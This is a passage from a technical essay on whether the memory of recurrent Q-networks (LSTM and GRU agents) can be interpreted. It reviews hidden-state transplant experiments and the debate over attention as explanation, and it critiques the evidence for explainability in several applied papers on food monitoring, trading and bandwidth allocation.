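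For recurrent Q-networks, the closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who altered past images rather than the hidden state and found that the chosen action could change many steps later. A direct edit to the hidden state would be easy to evaluate in the T-Maze. Researchers could run one episode with an Up sign and one with a Down sign, stop both in the same corridor cell, and exchange the hidden states. At the junction, the difference between the predicted values of the two turns should change from 4.1 to −4.1 in the first episode and from −4.1 to 4.1 in the second. They could then exchange only the part of the hidden state that a probe reads. If the difference changed by much less than 8.2, the network would also be using information in the hidden state that the probe doesn't read.

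### Transplanting a finished memory

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, did a similar transplant in agents that explore mazes. The agents had GRU memories and learned by evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that increase the reward. An agent plays the same maze several times and keeps its hidden state between attempts. It normally needs about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. When Li and colleagues started it with a hidden state copied from an agent that had already settled, the most common number of steps fell to about 50.

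To find which part of the hidden state was responsible, they used canonical correlation analysis to identify the directions that correlated most strongly with the shape of the agent's route. When they kept those directions and replaced everything else with random values, the agent still needed about 50 steps, but when they randomized only those directions, it needed about 250 again. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the same directions were both sufficient and necessary for the faster start. These step counts are the peaks of the distributions, so individual runs may have behaved differently.

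Li and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that differed by a tiny disturbance. The difference shrank over time in trained agents that had settled on a route, but grew in untrained networks. Because small changes to a settled memory fade, derivatives, which measure the effect of small changes, could miss most of the memory's influence, even though replacing the memory can save an agent about 200 steps of exploration. The transplant reveals that influence, but it cannot identify which observations during the original 250 steps the agent learned the route from.

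## What applied papers claim and what they show

Transplanting a hidden state can show what a network's memory does, but applied papers usually base their claims about temporal patterns on much simpler evidence. Singh, Garg and colleagues (2025) make the plainest claim of traceability in *Interpretable Hybrid Deep Q-Learning Framework for IoT-Based Food Spoilage Prediction*. They trained a Q-network with an LSTM layer and a simpler recurrent layer to monitor food from five sensor readings, and they write that these layers make it "possible to trace spoilage decisions back to specific sequences of sensor readings".

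By contrast, *Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?* (2026), which forecasts Bitcoin returns with a recurrent layer, an LSTM, states that the LSTM "does not directly provide explanations for its predictions". It adds SHAP, a Shapley-type attribution method, to score each feature at each time lag.

### Seven papers compared

The papers in the table below came from a few earlier leads and from searches of arXiv, PubMed Central and the open web. Most of the searches used keywords about explainability, so the table over-represents papers that mention explanations. The searches found no medical paper that combines an LSTM with a deep Q-network.

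Four of the seven papers combine the two. One is the food monitor. *Financial trading decision model based on deep reinforcement learning* (Fan et al., 2025), which is peer-reviewed, describes a system that trades shares in Deere and Bayer. *Temporally Encoded Double DQN for Proactive PRB Allocation* (Delavari, Wu and Farooq, 2026) describes one that divides a factory's radio bandwidth between heavy data traffic and urgent control messages. Tidwell and Tidwell (2025) built a stock-trading system for a university course.

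The other three papers are comparisons. Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, replace the LSTM with a transformer, which keeps past observations separate and combines them by attention. Alicioglu and Sun, in *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, look for temporal patterns in the play of a DQN that takes four stacked frames as input. *An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN* uses a GRU, but no reinforcement learning, to detect attacks on a computer network.

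| Paper | Network | Claim | Evidence | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | LSTM and simple recurrent Q-network | Decisions are traceable to "specific sequences of sensor readings" | Accuracy, reward and training measures | None among its measures |
| Tidwell and Tidwell | LSTM with attention, feeding a Q-network | Attention plots confirm the LSTM's "ability to capture temporal context" | Attention plots | None |
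| Fan et al. | LSTM Q-network | The LSTM "effectively captures long-term dependencies" | Higher returns and smaller losses | None |
| Delavari and colleagues | LSTM Q-network | Better performance, because the LSTM "captures short-term temporal patterns" | Higher reward and shorter queues | None, and no claim to explain decisions |
| Esslinger and colleagues | Transformer Q-network | The agent has learned "which observations are important" | Attention plots on a task with a known answer | None |
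| Alicioglu and Sun | DQN with four stacked frames | The method "captures the temporal dynamics" of the agent's behaviour | Recurring patterns in recorded games | None |
| *An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN* | GRU classifier | Predictions reflect "meaningful intrusion indicators" | SHAP values | Removing the top features lowered accuracy |

Delavari and colleagues claim only that their network performs better, so they did not need to test an explanation. Fan et al. call their approach interpretable, but they attribute this to how they construct the financial indicators, not to the LSTM. In other papers, a statement about time may only describe a component. For example, in *MMU-STCNN-BDQ*, a Q-network for steering radio beams, the phrase "encodes temporal context from past states" defines one term in an equation.

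Some designs keep the LSTM outside the Q-network. *Long Short-Term Memory–Model Predictive Control Speed Prediction-Based Double Deep Q-Network Energy Management*, which aims to improve fuel economy in hybrid vehicles, gives the Q-network a speed forecast. Engineers can check the forecast against the vehicle's actual speed, but they can't check a hidden state this way.

Fan et al. infer that the LSTM captured long-term dependencies because the network with an LSTM earned more, and lost less from its peaks, than a fully connected one. They also report an annualized return of 45.12 per cent, against 33.51 and 39.93 per cent for two rival methods. Both rivals also use an LSTM, so this comparison can't show what the LSTM contributes. The rivals' figures changed during peer review. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer objects that the draft gave their returns as 83.51 and 89.93 per cent, well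 above the return of the paper's own model. Only the first digits differ from the published figures, so the draft may have contained misprints.

The intrusion detector is the only one of the seven whose explanation was tested. Removing the features with the highest SHAP values substantially reduced its accuracy, so the classifier depends on them. But Baer and colleagues found that a similar removal test agreed poorly with planted answers. Some of the features, such as burst patterns and irregular timing, also already summarize behaviour over time, so a high score for one of them may reflect a pattern calculated before the data reached the GRU rather than one the GRU's memory detected.

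### A food monitor with no pattern to find

Singh and colleagues describe how they made their main dataset, so we can work out what a correct trace would look like. They drew 1,000 readings of temperature, humidity, moisture and two gases from normal distributions and added random noise. Nothing connects one reading to the next. A fixed rule determines the right answer from the current reading alone, and the agent gets +1 for matching it and −1 otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect later readings.

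Earlier readings therefore contain no information about the right answer, and a correct attribution for a well-trained network would assign them no importance. The paper gives a gradual build-up of gas as an example of a useful pattern, but in these data one could occur only by chance.

The LSTM may not have received earlier readings. The pseudocode stores each state as five rows, one per sensor, but LSTM software normally processes rows as time steps. If the network takes this array unchanged, it processes readings taken from five sensors at the same moment as if they were five successive time steps.

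A more basic problem is that the reported accuracy of 82 per cent seems too high. Level 1 is the right answer only when all five sensor readings are below their thresholds. Each threshold is one standard deviation above the sensor's mean, so this should happen about 42 per cent of the time, or 37 per cent with the added noise. The agent answered level 1 in 817 of 1,000 cases, so it could have been right about 600 times at most.

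That figure equals the share of 1s among its answers. The same is true of the network without memory, which answered 1 in 745 cases and has a reported accuracy of 74 per cent. This would happen if the program had counted 1 as the right answer every time, which it could have done if it compared readings rescaled to between 0 and 1 with thresholds such as 30 °C. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Singh and colleagues do not report such an error. If the inference is right, a network could have scored 100 per cent by always answering 1, so the task required neither memory nor sensor readings.

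The paper's measures of interpretability could not have revealed any of this, because none of them involves a past reading. They are accuracy, average reward per step, how fast the training error fell, and how fast the agent reduced its random exploration. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is just twice the accuracy minus one (0.63 for the agent with 817 matches). The speed at which exploration fell was a setting with the same value for every network.

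Singh and colleagues also point to the readable rule that sets the right answers. Saulières's survey counts a human-readable environment as a form of explanation, and it can be a useful one. Here, a reader can see from the rule that the emergency level never occurs, because an earlier line catches every reading with a high temperature. But the rule only explains how the environment marks the answers and doesn't describe how the network reaches them.

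### A stock trader with twelve channels

Tidwell and Tidwell's stock trader, a student project from the Georgia Institute of Technology, is worth working through because the two students describe each step from the data to the trade.

For each trading day, the program builds a block of 9 × 9 × 12 numbers. The 12 channels are five prices (open, high, low, close and adjusted close) and seven technical indicators, such as momentum and relative strength. A convolutional network reduces the block to 8 numbers. Separately, an LSTM reads the 12 channels one after another, as if they were 12 time steps of 81 numbers each. Attention then combines its 12 hidden states h₁ to h₁₂ into one vector:

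$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{12}e^{s_k}},\qquad c=\sum_{j=1}^{12}\alpha_j h_j$$

Here s_j is a learned score for hidden state h_j, and the weights α_j are positive and sum to 1. The network reduces the result to another 8 numbers. A Q-network then takes 17 inputs: these 8 numbers, the 8 from the convolutional network, and one number for whether the agent already holds the stock. It estimates the values of holding, selling and buying.

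Tidwell and Tidwell plotted the weights α_j during training. They report that the LSTM often favoured "more recent data or significant market events" and take this as confirmation that it captures temporal context.

The weights cannot show this, because steps 1 to 12 on the plot's axis are the order in which the LSTM reads the channels, not points in time. If the channels follow the order in which the students list them, the last one is the MACD indicator, and a high weight there falls on the hidden state formed after reading MACD. The order is also arbitrary. If the designers had put the closing price last instead of fourth, and the retrained network still gave it a high weight, the result would look like a preference for recent data.

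Any information about the past is inside the channels. The indicators summarize past prices, and the 81 numbers in each channel may be values from successive days, though Tidwell and Tidwell do not state what fills the grid. Each channel gets a single weight for all 81 numbers, so the plot can't distinguish yesterday's price from one 80 days earlier. They also do not describe the LSTM as carrying its hidden state from one day to the next, so its recurrence appears to run only across channels.

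Even a correct map of the LSTM's attention might be unrelated to the trading decision. Tidwell and Tidwell found that in some runs the Q-network made effectively no use of the outputs of the LSTM or the convolutional network. An attention plot from such a run could look as sensible as one from any other run.

The students' plots were more useful for debugging. Plots of the gradients showed that the error signal was fading before it reached the earlier layers, so the students changed the architecture. They also wrote that any definitive claim to beat the market would need further validation.

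A test of whether the agent uses temporal context would have to change the inputs from specific days. One could replace the latest ten days of prices with ten days from another period, recalculate the indicators, and measure how much the gap between the Q-values for buying and holding changes. Repeating this with the ten oldest days would show whether the agent favours recent data.

### Attention inside recurrent agents

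Soon after DRQN appeared, Sorokin and colleagues (2015) added attention to a recurrent Q-network, producing the Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network. Mott and colleagues (2019) used attention in a recurrent agent trained by an actor-critic method, aiming to make the agent more interpretable. According to Esslinger and colleagues, these designs use the recurrent layer's last output as a query. The network compares the query with each part of the latest observation and gives the most weight to the parts that match best.

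In a DRQN, this would give one weight for each of the 49 positions in the final convolutional layer's 7 × 7 maps of the current frame, and none for earlier frames. Like the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues, these weights can't show which past frames mattered.

We can learn something about the memory's inputs from a series of these maps. If the image reaches the LSTM only through the weighted sum, a region with almost no weight in a given frame can have added little of its own content to the memory at that step. The LSTM's gates determine what happens to the other regions' content afterwards, and the maps don't show the gates.

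More recent work still combines recurrence with attention. *Agile DQN* (AlMahamid and Grolinger, 2025) uses recurrent attention in a Q-network that steers drones around obstacles. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) adds spatial attention masks to an actor-critic agent with an LSTM and to Rainbow, an extended form of DQN, and describes the resulting models as interpretable. The masks work the same way in Rainbow, which normally has no recurrent layer, so any gain in interpretability comes from the masks and not from recurrence.

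### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention weights are easy to take as explanations because the network computes them and they seem to show how much each input contributed. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) recommends attention for recurrent networks on the grounds that the weights indicate each input's importance to the current prediction.

Jain and Wallace challenged this reading in 2019 in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied networks that process text, mostly with a recurrent layer followed by attention. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that we can't attribute a prediction to the words the network attended to if weights on other words would have produced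 the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that a network learns its attention together with all its other parts, so weights constructed afterwards for a single input are not ones the network would have produced. As a stricter test, they trained complete networks to give similar predictions with different attention. They also transferred attention weights to a simpler model without a recurrent layer. The original weights helped that model more than the artificial alternatives did, which suggests that the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

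The disagreement is over whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify the one reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a prediction can have several explanations, and ask whether the learned weights are better than chance or than deliberately misleading ones. On either view, researchers cannot assume that the weights are faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests gave different results on different datasets, so evidence from one network does not transfer to another.

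The dispute remains unsettled in general. Esslinger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers were still studying attention as a tool for explanation, and then used it to interpret their agent. The 2024 guide's description is closer to the view that Jain and Wallace criticized. An attention plot for a Q-network is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own test on that network and task.

### What a weight on a hidden state covers

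Recurrence makes attention weights harder to interpret, because each hidden state summarizes many inputs. *Multi-gas pollutant detection based on sparrow search algorithm optimized ALSTM-FCN* introduces attention for an LSTM classifier and says that each vector attention combines "contains information for the entire input sequence", with a focus on nearby elements. In an LSTM that reads in one direction, the vector at step j can contain information from every input up to j.

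Suppose we add attention over past hidden states to a Q-network in the T-Maze, and the LSTM has stored the sign perfectly. At the junction, a linear layer turns the combined vector c into Q-values. The gap between turning up and turning down is then a weighted sum:

$$Q(\text{up})-Q(\text{down})=\sum_j \alpha_j\,g_j,\qquad g_j=(w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{down}})^{\top}h_j$$

For simplicity, this leaves out the constant bias terms. If every hidden state contains the sign in the same form, each g_j can equal 4.1. The gap is then 4.1 for any attention weights, because they sum to 1. The network could put all its attention on the last corridor cell, and the plot would show a corridor observation as the reason for the turn, even though only the sign determines it. This is a simple case of what Jain and Wallace found, since completely different weights give the same output.

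Even when the hidden states differ, the state with the larger attention weight can contribute less to the gap. For example, if two states have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and g_j values of 0.1 and 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5.

To find the effect of a small change in one input x_i, we need to include every later hidden state that it reached and every weight that it altered:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j\ge i}\alpha_j\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}+\sum_j h_j\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_i}$$

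An attention plot shows only the attention weights α_i. It would come closer to an attribution if the network applied attention to separate inputs, as input-cell attention does. The first layer of Esslinger's transformer also applies attention to separate observations, but its second layer combines vectors that each already contain a mix of observations.

### From better reward to a tested explanation

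Delavari and colleagues provide good evidence that past readings can improve performance. They compared a network without memory to LSTMs that received the last 4, 8 or 16 readings. Under moderate and heavy load, the LSTM with 16 readings met more of the demand for bandwidth and kept queues shorter. However, a better reward does not show that the network recognizes a production cycle.

The simulated factory has no regular cycle for the LSTM to recognize. It switches at random between machining, assembly and both at once, and the time spent in each phase follows an exponential distribution, so how long a phase has lasted doesn't help predict when it will end. The LSTM could still raise the reward by using past readings to infer the current phase, detect whether a queue is growing, or average out short bursts of traffic. Shuffling the 15 older readings before the network sees them would help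 narrow down these explanations. If the Q-values hardly changed, the network would be using something like an average, which doesn't depend on the order of the readings.

If shuffling did change the decisions, we would know that the network uses the order of past readings, but not which pattern it responds to. Alicioglu and Sun's study shows how easily a pattern in an agent's behaviour can be mistaken for a pattern in its network. They turned each moment of a Pong game into a five-letter code for the ball's position, the paddle's position, the action and the reward. They then looked back six time steps from the most frequent codes and found five recurring ball paths. In one game, the DQN scored 18 of its 21 points on a single path, while its paddle stayed in the same zone. They conclude that the agent anticipates the ball and waits for it.

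The description may be accurate for the game, but this DQN sees only the last four frames, so a six-step path is longer than its input. The agent, the opponent and the rules of Pong together produce the pattern. Since it appeared in the play of a network with no memory, finding such a pattern in an LSTM agent's play would not show that the pattern is in the LSTM.

A plausible plot is even weaker evidence if almost any plot would have looked plausible. Tidwell and Tidwell report that their weights favoured recent data or significant events, a description broad enough to fit many random sets of weights. Esslinger and colleagues have a better case because they know which observation should matter. In their task, the colour of a beacon indicates which of two flags the agent should reach. In the example they show, every later observation attends strongly to the one with the green beacon.

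The plot leaves out all weights below 0.2, so an observation with a weight of 0.3 could be the only one visible even though the others together had 0.7. The agent succeeded in only about 75 per cent of episodes on this task. Comparing its attention in successful and failed episodes would be a simple check. If it attended to the beacon just as strongly before going to the wrong flag, attention to the beacon would not be enough to explain its choices. A stronger test would be to change the beacon's colour in the recorded history and see whether the agent chose the other flag.

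The best argument that recurrent Q-networks are traceable is that an engineer with the weights and a recording of the inputs can rerun any decision with different past readings. Nobody can do this with a human trader's memory. On this reading, Singh and colleagues are right that a decision can be traced to a sequence, although they have not done it.

The bandwidth controller would be convenient for testing which past inputs affect a prediction. Its LSTM processes a fixed window of 16 readings with six numbers each, so the whole input is 96 numbers. Replacing them one at a time takes 96 runs of a small network, and testing every pair takes 4,560. The list of inputs is short and complete because the window is fixed, so a network without recurrence that received the same 16 readings would be just as easy to test.

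The numbers also depend on one another, since each backlog follows from the previous backlog, the traffic that arrived and the traffic sent. Changing one number alone could create a history that the factory would never produce. Researchers could instead search the simulator's runs for pairs of windows that end in nearly the same reading but have different histories, and compare the network's Q-values. If the gap between the Q-values of the two best actions differs within a pair, the earlier readings probably caused the difference. Researchers could then swap parts of the two histories to find out which readings caused it.
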